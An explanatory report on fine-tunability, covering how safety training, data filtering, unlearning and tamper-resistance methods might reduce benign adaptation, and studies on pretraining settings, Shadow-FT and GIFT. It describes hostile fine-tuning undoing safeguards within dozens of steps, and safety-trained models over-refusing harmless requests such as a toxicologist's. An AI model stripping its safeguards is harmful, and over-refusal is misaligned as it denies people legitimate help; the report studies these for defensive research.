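# Fine-tunability and the safety measures that may reduce it

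## What is fine-tunability, and which safety measures could harm it?

Fine-tunability is how well people can train a released AI model further for a new harmless purpose, such as a medical speciality, a minority language or a company's own code, and how little data and computing power this takes. This further training, called fine-tuning, continues to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) using a smaller, chosen dataset. Ordinary benchmarks do not measure fine-tunability because they test a model as it is, so a safety measure could make a model harder to adapt without changing any benchmark score.

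### A hospital adapts a model

Radiologists write their findings as free text. Before a hospital can search its archive for every recent brain haemorrhage, for example, someone has to turn that text into labels. Large commercial models do this well, but a hospital generally cannot send patient data to an outside company, the fees add up over a whole archive, and the provider can change or withdraw the model. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative at Emory University in Atlanta, described in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*. They trained Gemma-3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, on 2,000 real head-CT reports labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

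They then tested it on 100 reports that radiologists had labelled. They used macro-F1, a score that falls with missed cases and false alarms, averaged here over four classes of haemorrhage. A perfect score is 1. Gemma scored 0.667 before training and 0.845 after, compared with 0.850 for GPT-4o. The margin of error is wide because there were so few test reports (0.777 to 0.908 for the tuned model), but the gain is clear. The team estimates that the training would fit on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

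Fine-tunability covers the size of that gain, the data and hardware it required (here, 2,000 reports and a single card), and the model's final score. That score, called fine-tuning accuracy, is measured on a harmless task after the model is fine-tuned on it. The results depend on the training data as well as the model. When the team trained the same Gemma on 2,000 reports invented by GPT-4o, it finished at 0.645, no better than it began. Because the data can also cause a poor result, attributing one to a safety measure requires an undefended control, which is the same model without the measure, fine-tuned in the same way.

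### How a model gets from raw text to a specialist task

Developers train a language model in stages. These are unusually easy to see in Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions as well as the final models. In pretraining, the model learns from text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion more to strengthen areas such as mathematics and code, and a final batch to help the model handle long documents. The result is a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

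Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. The main Olmo 3 models were first trained to imitate example answers, then to learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Last came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training favours the attempts that score well. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Some developers release only the final model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese model of the same size, has no released base version, so anyone who fine-tunes it starts with the effects of its post-training.

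Hospitals fine-tune both base models and instruction-tuned ones. In *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Meta's LLaMA-3-8B at University Hospital Erlangen for about 58 hours on 14,479 physician letters. The resulting model could write the body of a letter in the department's style from the patient's details. Mansuri and colleagues also call their starting point a "base model", but the Gemma model that scored 0.667 had already been instruction-tuned.

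Both hospitals used supervised fine-tuning. Each training example pairs an input with the desired output, and training makes that output more likely. Both also avoided changing all the parameters, by means of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model stores most of its parameters in large matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix and learns a small correction to it:

$$W_1 = W_0 + BA$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and $W_1$ is the adapted one. $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Their product has the same shape as $W_0$, but it takes far fewer numbers to specify when $r$, the rank, is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, Emory's choice, LoRA adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% of that. Storing the frozen matrices at low precision saves more memory. *Generative Large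 Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* describes fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model this way on four 24 GB GPUs, in work on Spanish-language health records.

Reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't require correct answers for the model to copy. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program that gives each response a numerical score. Training then adjusts the model's weights (its parameters) to make high-scoring responses more likely. Reinforcement fine-tuning can also follow supervised fine-tuning. In *RASPER* (2026), a local model first learned to summarize hospital discharge notes by copying summaries from a larger model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for summaries that helped predict what happened to the patient. The supervised stage came first because reinforcement learning can be unstable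 in a model that hasn't been prepared for the task.

When a model lacks knowledge, developers may instead use continued pretraining, which the survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes as more next-token prediction on text from one field. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen models on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text, then blended the new weights with the old ones to preserve the ability to follow instructions. An AI judge's preference for the adapted models' answers reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions took 3.5 billion. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06, from six models), but it suggests that anyone measuring fine-tunability by how answers sound could overestimate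 how much medicine a model has learned.

### Downloading the weights or renting the training

Gemma and LLaMA are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters and change them. The hospital chooses the training method, keeps its data on site and needs nobody's permission. With a fine-tuning service, the customer instead uploads data, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result through the company's interface. *Customize your model to improve its performance for your use case* lists the methods AWS offers, and AWS charges by the number of tokens processed. Customers of these services do not control how long a fine-tuned model stays available. OpenAI runs a fine-tuned model only until it retires the base model, and it has already closed its fine-tuning platform to new users.

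Some developers offer both routes. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines released the weights of its model Inkling and also offers it for training on its own service, Tinker. Simon Willison, who writes a technology weblog, quotes the company as saying that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The company still recommends it as a base for customization, and so treats adaptability as a selling point separate from benchmark rank.

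The two routes differ in what the developer can still control. A developer that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training data, restrict the training and test the result. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that once the weights are public, users can trivially switch off any external filter, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Any lasting protection has to be in the weights, where it may also affect harmless training.

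### Safety measures that could get in the way

The most common measure is safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. It changes what the model does with its knowledge but may leave the knowledge in place.

Two other approaches target a model's knowledge. Data filtering removes dangerous material before pretraining, so the model never learns it. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or abilities from a finished model. Both could hurt performance on near-domain tasks, which are harmless but close in content to what the safeguard blocks. For example, vaccine research is close in content to the misuse of pathogens. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one small adjustment of the parameters). Casper and colleagues note that the filter also discarded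 many harmless documents.

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone ordinary safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps. Developers have therefore tried to train models to resist tampering. *Antibody* (2026) describes one method, TAR, which aims to keep the model's error on harmful material high even after an attacker has trained the model on that material. Casper and colleagues report that the best resistance confirmed by outside testers lasted only several hundred steps. They add that the methods that do resist tampering tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

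A more radical idea is to deliberately make the model hard to train, either for particular tasks or for anyone without authorization. Researchers have proposed models that stop being useful when someone trains them for harm, and have also proposed locking the weights cryptographically.

The remaining measures constrain the fine-tuning itself. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, lists filtering the content of the customer's data, mixing in safety examples, adding a penalty for unsafe behaviour, and freezing layers. A company can impose these measures on its own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose whether to use them.

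### The four immunization conditions

A defence that ruins the model is easy to build, so researchers needed to say what a good one must preserve. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, proposed a standard. They imagine an attacker who has a harmful dataset and a limited budget of training steps, too small to train a language model from scratch. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness and a maximum acceptable level. Four conditions then define an "immunized" model:

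- Resistance: training on harmful data does not push the model past the acceptable level. In the strong version it never does, however long the attacker trains. In the weak version it takes more steps than the attacker can afford.
- Stability: before any fine-tuning, the protected model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the unprotected one.
- Generalization: the defence also works against harmful data that the defender did not have, whether from the same domain or, more ambitiously, from another.
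- Trainability: the protected model can still learn harmless tasks, at about the usual speed.

In machine learning, "stability" also commonly means how well a model keeps its existing abilities and safeguards while it learns something new. Researchers usually contrast it with plasticity, a network's capacity to keep learning from new data. Rosati and colleagues' stability condition instead compares two models before anyone fine-tunes them, so it involves no new learning.

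They write the trainability condition as follows:

$$\min_{\theta}\, g\!\left(M^{*}_{\theta[t_1]}, D_{\text{ok}}\right) \approx \min_{\theta}\, g\!\left(M_{\theta[t_2]}, D_{\text{ok}}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

$M^{*}$ is the protected model and $M$ is the unprotected one. $\theta[t]$ is a model's parameters $\theta$ after $t$ training steps, with $t_1$ for the protected model's steps and $t_2$ for the unprotected model's. The function $g$ measures performance on a harmless dataset, $D_{\text{ok}}$. Rosati and colleagues introduce $g$ as a measure of capability, but this formula minimizes it, so here it makes sense only as an error or loss, where lower is better. So $\min_{\theta}$ is the lowest error that training reaches, $\approx$ means "about equal to", and $\epsilon$ is the small difference in steps that the evaluator will tolerate. The formula means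 that the protected model should become about as good at the harmless task as the unprotected one, in a similar number of steps.

The evaluator must decide how close counts as "about equal", how large $\epsilon$ may be, and above all which $D_{\text{ok}}$ to use. A defence might satisfy the condition when $D_{\text{ok}}$ consists of legal summaries but fail when it consists of vaccine research. Rosati and colleagues also make trainability optional, since a model that can't learn anything new still hinders attackers, though they stress that harmless training is valuable to society.

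Their own small demonstration shows that a defended model can remain stable but lose trainability. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to favour refusals and to score badly on harmful answers, then attacked it. After 75 steps of harmful training, GPT-4 still rated its answers as being as harmless as the original model's had been before any attack. Its performance on a sample of ordinary text also held up. But it could no longer learn a harmless task, turning sentences about video games into structured records. They tested only one model, with a crude defence that they offered only as an illustration.

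### Three losses that are easy to confuse

If Google DeepMind had added a new safeguard to Gemma before Emory downloaded it, three things could have gone wrong. Invented numbers based on the Emory scores can illustrate each one.

The protected model might score 0.60 before fine-tuning, where the real one scored 0.667. This lower starting ability would be a failure of stability in Rosati and colleagues' sense. Benchmarks can detect it, and the hospital may not mind if fine-tuning on the same 2,000 reports still raises the model's score to 0.845.

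The model might instead start at 0.667 as before but stop improving at 0.75, or need 10,000 reports to reach 0.845. In either case it learns less during fine-tuning, which is a loss of fine-tunability itself. Researchers can detect this loss only by fine-tuning both the model and an undefended control and comparing the results.

Finally, the model might reach 0.845 on schedule but then answer dangerous questions that it used to refuse. In this case, the fine-tuning succeeded but also removed the safeguards. *GradShield* (2026) cites a large body of evidence that even benign fine-tuning reduces refusals, but notes that small choices in the evaluation can change the measured safety considerably. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the training rewards doing the task but not keeping the safeguards. The survey recommends freezing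 parts of the model where possible, or penalizing changes to them. Both measures limit how much the model can change, so they may also reduce what it can learn.

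## Can two models with equal benchmark scores differ in how well they fine-tune?

Yes. Researchers have pretrained models that differed in one setting and had almost identical benchmark scores, but the same fine-tuning produced different results. None of these models had a safeguard, so ordinary training choices can change fine-tunability on their own. The differences are usually a few percentage points, and a much stronger model still tends to perform better after fine-tuning than a much weaker one.

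### One setting, similar scores, different results

Weight decay gives the cleanest example. At each step of training, the optimizer adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's error, then shrinks them slightly towards zero:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \gamma_t \lambda \theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the parameters before the step, $\theta'_t$ the parameters after the error-reducing adjustment, and $\gamma_t$ the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. The weight decay $\lambda$, which developers commonly set to 0.1, controls the shrinking.

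In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different values of weight decay $\lambda$. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks: six on step-by-step reasoning (including mathematics and medical questions), five on language and common sense, and one on answering harmful prompts safely.

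One group of 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models was pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, the models averaged 0.49, 0.49 and 0.50 on five standard benchmarks. These scores were effectively tied, but after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, the model with $\lambda$ at 1.0 did best.

When the team pretrained the same design on seven times as much text, the order reversed, and the default model led on the benchmarks with 0.61 against 0.60 and 0.56. It also had the lowest pretraining loss, which measures error in predicting text (2.6088, against 2.6208 and 2.7064). Yet both of the other models did noticeably better after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, so a developer who chose by pretraining loss would have picked the model that adapted least well to those tasks.

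Across all the models, lower pretraining loss tended to go with better fine-tuned results. But each group had ten models or fewer, and leaving out a single model could change the sign of the correlation. The evidence for an effect of weight decay is stronger, because the team varied weight decay while holding the other settings constant. The effect also persisted across 216 fine-tuning runs with different learning rates, batch sizes and fine-tuning weight decay. Models with stronger weight decay overfitted their pretraining text less, and a simple classifier could more easily identify the topic or sentiment of a text from their internal activity. These differences may explain the effect, but Han and colleagues describe the explanations as correlational.

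The learning rate can cause a similar reversal. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the final loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared this practice with keeping the rate constant after a short warm-up. They then fine-tuned every model to follow instructions, using the best learning rate they found for each. The table shows how many percentage points the constant-rate model was ahead of or behind the best conventional model at each stage. "Mid-training" is a second stage of pretraining on selected high-quality text.

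| Model and pretraining | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B on 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B on 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In every row, the constant-rate model performs worse than its counterpart before fine-tuning but better afterward. The gains are small, but they appear across two model sizes and several training lengths.

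### Why longer pretraining can hurt

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took published checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, as is normal with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2% worse on the science questions in ARC. This put it at about the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The team calls this effect "catastrophic overtraining", though the losses were small.

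They think this happens because longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. To test this, they pretrained small models on different amounts of text and added random noise of the same size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its ability to predict ordinary text. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so it also improves when measured with the noise added. Later, the growing sensitivity outweighs the improvement, and the model with noise added gets worse.

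A simplified mathematical version makes the trade-off explicit. Springer and colleagues consider a two-layer linear network that learns features of its data one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. Let $\sigma_n$ be the size of the $n$th feature, $d$ the width of the network and $\gamma^2$ the variance of the noise. Learning the feature removes $\sigma_n^2$ of error from the undisturbed network. It also gives the noise something new to damage, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. The disturbed network's error therefore changes by at least

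$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

For a large feature this is negative, so learning it helps. Once the remaining features are smaller than $2d\gamma^2$, each one the network learns makes the disturbed network worse. This happens earlier when the disturbance is larger.

Fine-tuning differs from random noise, so the team also fine-tuned a 30-million-parameter model on six tasks after pretraining it on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They chose the best learning rate for each case. Very long pretraining eventually worsened performance on the new task for two of the six tasks, and worsened the model's prediction of general text for four. Much of the harm was therefore a loss of old abilities, which is what machine learning researchers usually mean by a failure of stability. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can protect those abilities, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

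The evidence from full-sized models has two weaknesses. First, Springer's team found no such loss in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Second, the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one training run with a falling learning rate, so the later checkpoint had a lower rate as well as more training. Results from Yano and colleagues suggest the lower rate could account for part of the loss. The effect remained when Springer's team removed this confound by lowering every model's rate to zero, but those models had at most 90 million parameters.

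Training length and learning rate may both affect fine-tuning through sharpness, which is how steeply a model's error rises when its parameters move away from their current values. Yano's team found that models trained with a decaying learning rate were two to three times as sharp as those trained with a constant one. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.709, from only a handful of models).

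### Equal starts, unequal gains from reinforcement learning

The largest gap comes from Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models on the game, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

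The researchers traced the difference to habits that the starting score did not measure. Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes appears in successful attempts, so it had less to strengthen in Llama. When the team first fine-tuned Llama on worked examples containing these habits, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen in the reinforcement learning that followed. Examples with wrong answers worked equally well if they showed these habits, but filler text of the same length did not help.

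Llama also caught up after further pretraining on mathematical text selected for the same habits. The gap mattered to anyone training these two models on Countdown, but it reflected Llama's earlier training rather than a lasting limit on what it could learn. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) similarly warn that one model family can seem better than another because its developers trained it on more material resembling the test. They recommend fine-tuning all the models on the same relevant data before comparing them.

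### Stronger models usually stay ahead

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied that remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the same training data and then ranked the models. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average agreement rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after.

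A single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in the fine-tuned scores, and for 93% within one model family, so a model that adapts well to one task tends to adapt well to others. Base models that were better at predicting ordinary text before fine-tuning also tended to perform better afterwards. This is the best evidence against treating adaptability as separate from general strength. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) provides similar evidence for reinforcement learning, which made model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks more similar.

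But the 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such large differences in size can hide subtler differences. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. This makes the rankings cleaner but may discard some of the cases in which models differed most in their ability to learn. Their results also confirm that equal scores on one benchmark can mislead, since one model's score may come from familiarity with the test and another's from general strength.

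Predicting fine-tuning results is much harder among models of the same size. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model with different training data and objectives, then tried to predict which of any two would do better after fine-tuning. Choosing the version that was better at predicting the next token gave the wrong answer more than 60% of the time, which is worse than chance. The different objectives probably explain part of this, because some versions had learned to fill in missing passages, a skill that can help fine-tuning but that next-token prediction doesn't measure.

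The best single predictor was a model's score on question answering when the prompt included a few worked examples. It correctly predicted which version would fine-tune better in 70% to 77% of pairs, depending on the task. Its accuracy was about 90% for the fifth of pairs that differed most after fine-tuning, but close to chance for the fifth that differed least.

### How large is the independent part?

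How much models with equal benchmark scores differ in fine-tunability depends on which models are compared, and no study gives a single figure. Across models of very different sizes, general strength explains most of the variation in how well they fine-tune. Zhang's main factor leaves 14% of the variation unexplained, which is a rough upper limit on any separate component because it includes measurement noise.

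Among similar models, the score before fine-tuning explains much less of the variation in the score after it. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of models pretrained on nine data mixtures on 20 benchmarks, before and after instruction tuning. The average correlation was 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for models with 1 billion. A correlation of 0.59 means that the earlier scores account for about a third of the variation in the later ones. Some of the rest is noise rather than adaptability, because noise can easily obscure small differences between nine similar models. The correlation also depended heavily on the benchmark, and was negative on two benchmarks for the smaller models.

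The independent part looks modest in percentage points. Changing the learning-rate schedule moved fine-tuned scores by about one point relative to the best alternative, and the extra pretraining of OLMo-1B lowered them by two or three. By comparison, Emory's radiology model gained about 18 points from fine-tuning, though on a different scale. The 30-point gap in Countdown is much larger, but it comes from one game and two models that differed in many ways, and a little preparation closed it.

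A researcher testing a safeguard cannot ignore these effects, because the protected model and its undefended control are usually the same size and have similar scores. Benchmarks are least informative when models are this similar, and a difference of one or two points matters most. A hospital choosing between a 1-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one can mostly ignore these effects.

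### Training settings that can pass for a safety effect

Suppose a developer adds a safeguard through an extra stage of training, then compares the model before and after. The protected model has trained on more tokens and perhaps had its learning rate lowered again. Either could make it harder to fine-tune, in which case the same amount of training on unrelated text might have had the same effect. Repeated rounds of training can also reduce a network's plasticity, whatever the training data.

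If the developer trained the protected model with stronger weight decay than the unprotected one, the resulting gain in adaptability might cancel out a loss caused by the safeguard. The two models would then fine-tune equally well, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had not reduced adaptability.

A fair control therefore needs the same learning-rate schedule, weight decay and number of training steps as the protected model, with neutral data in place of the safety data. For data filtering, this means pretraining both models from scratch under the same settings. A protected model may fine-tune poorly at the control's best learning rate but well at another, so researchers need to search for the best rate for each model, as Yano's team did.

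We don't yet know how much these settings matter in safety training. The experiments on weight decay, learning rate and training length all changed pretraining, where a setting acts over billions of tokens. The settings might have a much smaller effect in a safety stage lasting a few hundred steps. Until someone measures that effect, a loss of one or two points, or no loss, in a study without a matched control is weak evidence about whether a safeguard does harm.

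## Does ordinary safety training make a model harder to adapt?

No study has yet shown that ordinary safety training makes a model harder to adapt. Fine-tuning a finished, instruction-tuned model often brings little gain and sometimes makes the model worse, but such models have had much other training too, so safety training may not be the cause. In the closest thing to a controlled test, Llama-2 models trained on safety examples learned harmless tasks at least about as well as models that were not.

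### How post-training could get in the way

A base model spreads its probability over many ways of continuing a text. Post-training concentrates that probability on a few styles of answer. Fine-tuning then penalizes the model for assigning low probability to tokens in the new data. The penalty for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so a token at 50% adds a penalty of 0.7 and one at 1% adds 4.6. If a hospital's text is terse and the model's usual answers are chatty, much of the early training goes into changing the model's style rather than teaching it medicine.

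Fixed habits can also directly worsen a model's results. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Instruct Models for Free* that instruction-tuned models tend to give long, conversational answers, which are a problem when a task calls for a single label or an exact phrase from a document.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model may learn to react to alarming words rather than harmful intent, and then refuse a toxicologist who asks about lethal doses. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by using harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones for half of their 10,000 safety examples. After fine-tuning on mathematics, film reviews or code, their models refused only about 1% of harmless prompts of this kind. However, a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful requests with compliant answers, which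 would weaken refusals anyway. The result therefore doesn't show how well ordinary specialist data stops a model from refusing harmless requests.

New data may also overwrite what post-training achieved. *GIFT* (Ruan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the parameters of instruction-tuned models as "finely balanced" between reasoning, instruction following and robustness, and argues that simple fine-tuning easily upsets the balance. Amazon likewise claims that finished models are hard to steer. Very long pretraining may make a model fragile in a similar way. Of all these problems, only the refusals come specifically from safety training, and the rest could arise in a model trained purely to be helpful.

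### Shadow-FT: train the base model, keep the finished one

In *Shadow-FT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models on 2,000 general instruction examples and tested them on 19 benchmarks of mathematics, code, and knowledge and reasoning. Each score below averages the results of full fine-tuning and LoRA.

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned directly | Shadow-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
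| Qwen-3-4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 70.6 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4 | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |

Direct tuning hurt the three Qwen 3 models, helped Llama-3.1-8B by about a point and barely changed the other three. The effect also depended on the tuning method, as Qwen-3-4B's code score stayed at 66.4 with full fine-tuning but fell to 59.6 with LoRA.

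The last column comes from a workaround. Wu's team noticed that the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model have nearly the same weights, and measured the gap as

$$\sigma = \frac{\sum |W_B - W_I|}{\sum |W_B| + \sum |W_I|}$$

Here $W_B$ is a weight matrix in the base model, $W_I$ is the same matrix in the instruction-tuned model, and the sums run over all their entries. Identical matrices give $\sigma = 0$. For Llama-3.1-8B, $\sigma$ averages 0.016, and it stays below 0.05 for every model the team checked. Because the denominator includes the weights of both models, 0.016 means post-training changed the weights by about 3% of their average size.

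When two models are this close, an adjustment learned on one may also work on the other. Shadow-FT therefore fine-tunes the base model and adds the change in its weights to the instruction-tuned model:

$$W_I^{+} = W_I + (W_B^{+} - W_B)$$

$W_B^{+}$ is the base model's matrix after fine-tuning, and $W_I^{+}$ is the final result. The method takes no more compute than direct tuning, but it works only if the developer has released the base model. It beat direct tuning for all seven models, by 0.2 to 3.7 points. None of the 19 benchmarks tests safety, so the scores can't be used to tell whether the finished models still refuse harmful requests.

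Wu and colleagues compared the two versions of Qwen3-8B during training to find out why the base model learned better. The instruction-tuned version began with a loss 22.6% higher and a gradient (the size of the adjustment indicated by the data) 3.25 times as large. After 61 steps, its loss was only 2.4% higher. They attribute the difference to resistance from the model's instruction-following habits. If they are right, most of that resistance was gone within those 61 steps.

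The benchmark scores mainly measure how tuning changed abilities the models already had. The 2,000 examples were general, and the developers had already worked heavily on mathematics and code, so tuning had little room to improve these abilities and much more room to damage them. Direct tuning did far better when the data taught a specific skill. On questions about charts, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B went from 30.92 to 79.92 after training on 10,000 chart examples, and Gemma-3-27B went from 41.92 to 60.28. Shadow-FT scored only 0.7 and 3.5 points higher than direct tuning. On the general benchmarks, direct tuning also raised the averages of Falcon3-10B and Yi-6B by two to three points, slightly more than Shadow-FT did.

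A medical experiment is harder to interpret. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 1,000 medical reasoning examples and averaged its scores on five medical tests. Direct tuning lowered the instruction-tuned model's average from 32.20 to 31.35, while Shadow-FT raised it to 34.90. But the base model improved only from 29.54 to 30.09. Its scores may understate what it learned, since base models often fail to answer in the form a test requires. Still, a gain of about half a point is weak evidence that base models learn medicine much more easily.

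### What direct tuning damages

Ruan and colleagues found much larger losses. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested them on five sets of competition and university mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell from 16.8 to 8.9, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.3 to 21.2. They trained for one pass in batches of 256, or about eight steps. This probably disturbed the way the models worked through a problem, since it seems unlikely that eight steps erased half of what they knew about mathematics.

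Some of the damage may also come from the experimental set-up. Ruan and colleagues sampled answers with a lot of randomness, which they say amplifies the losses of directly tuned models. They also used the same learning rate for every method, and a lower rate might have damaged these models less.

The medical results show more clearly what was lost. After training on 10,000 questions from the MedMCQA dataset, Llama-3.1-8B improved slightly on that dataset's own test, from 57.4 to 57.9, but fell from 55.2 to 50.0 and from 75.1 to 64.0 on two other medical tests. This loss of related abilities is a failure of stability in the usual machine learning sense.

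GIFT tries to avoid this. Like Shadow-FT, it fine-tunes the base model and transfers the change, but it first asks the instruction-tuned model how likely it finds each token of the training answers. That probability, $q_t$, then sets how much the token counts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} q_t \left(-\log p_t\right)$$

$p_t$ is the probability the base model gives token $t$ during training. Tokens that the finished model would almost never write, many of which reflect choices of wording, now have little influence. Such tokens supplied about 80% of the training signal in Shadow-FT and about 30% in GIFT.

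With this change, Llama-3.1-8B reached 22.0 in mathematics and Qwen2.5-7B reached 42.9, both above their scores before tuning. Llama's average on the three medical tests rose from 62.6 to 68.8, whereas direct tuning had lowered it to 57.3. Shadow-FT was less reliable here and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics average to 38.0. These results suggest that finished models can still learn new material, and that much of the difficulty seems to come from training that conflicts with their existing style.

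Partial adaptation offers another way to study the effect of post-training, without any further training at all. İrsoy and colleagues mixed the weights of base and finished models in different proportions:

$$W_\lambda = W_B + \lambda\,(W_I - W_B)$$

The mixture is the base model at $\lambda = 0$ and the finished model at $\lambda = 1$. The team tried nine values of $\lambda$ on 18 models, using 21 language tasks with a few worked examples in each prompt. Every model did best at a value below 1, often near the middle. Llama-3 8B scored 59.4 as a base model, 58.3 as a finished model and 61.9 halfway between. But the halfway version was much worse at following open-ended instructions, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell by almost 16 points. With the best mixture for the newer Llama-3.3 70B, the win rate fell by less than one point.

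İrsoy and colleagues suggest that post-training makes models wordy or causes them to forget some of their pretraining. Their experiment shows that it suppresses some ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas learning from a prompt does not, so a model could be weaker at one and still good at the other.

### A finished model that gained 15 points

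Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, had far more success with direct tuning. Analog circuits, such as amplifiers and filters, handle continuously varying signals, and relatively little text about their design is publicly available. The team turned 20 textbooks into about 15,000 worked questions and added 20,000 general reasoning examples. Training on this mixture raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy on 1,181 multiple-choice questions about analog circuits from 68.92% to 84.59%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, a model roughly 20 times its size.

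That run included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's output. Without the penalty, the model still reached 81.88%. The general reasoning examples alone raised the score to 79.93%, so not all of the gain was circuit knowledge. But all of it came from fine-tuning a model that had already gone through ordinary post-training, including safety training.

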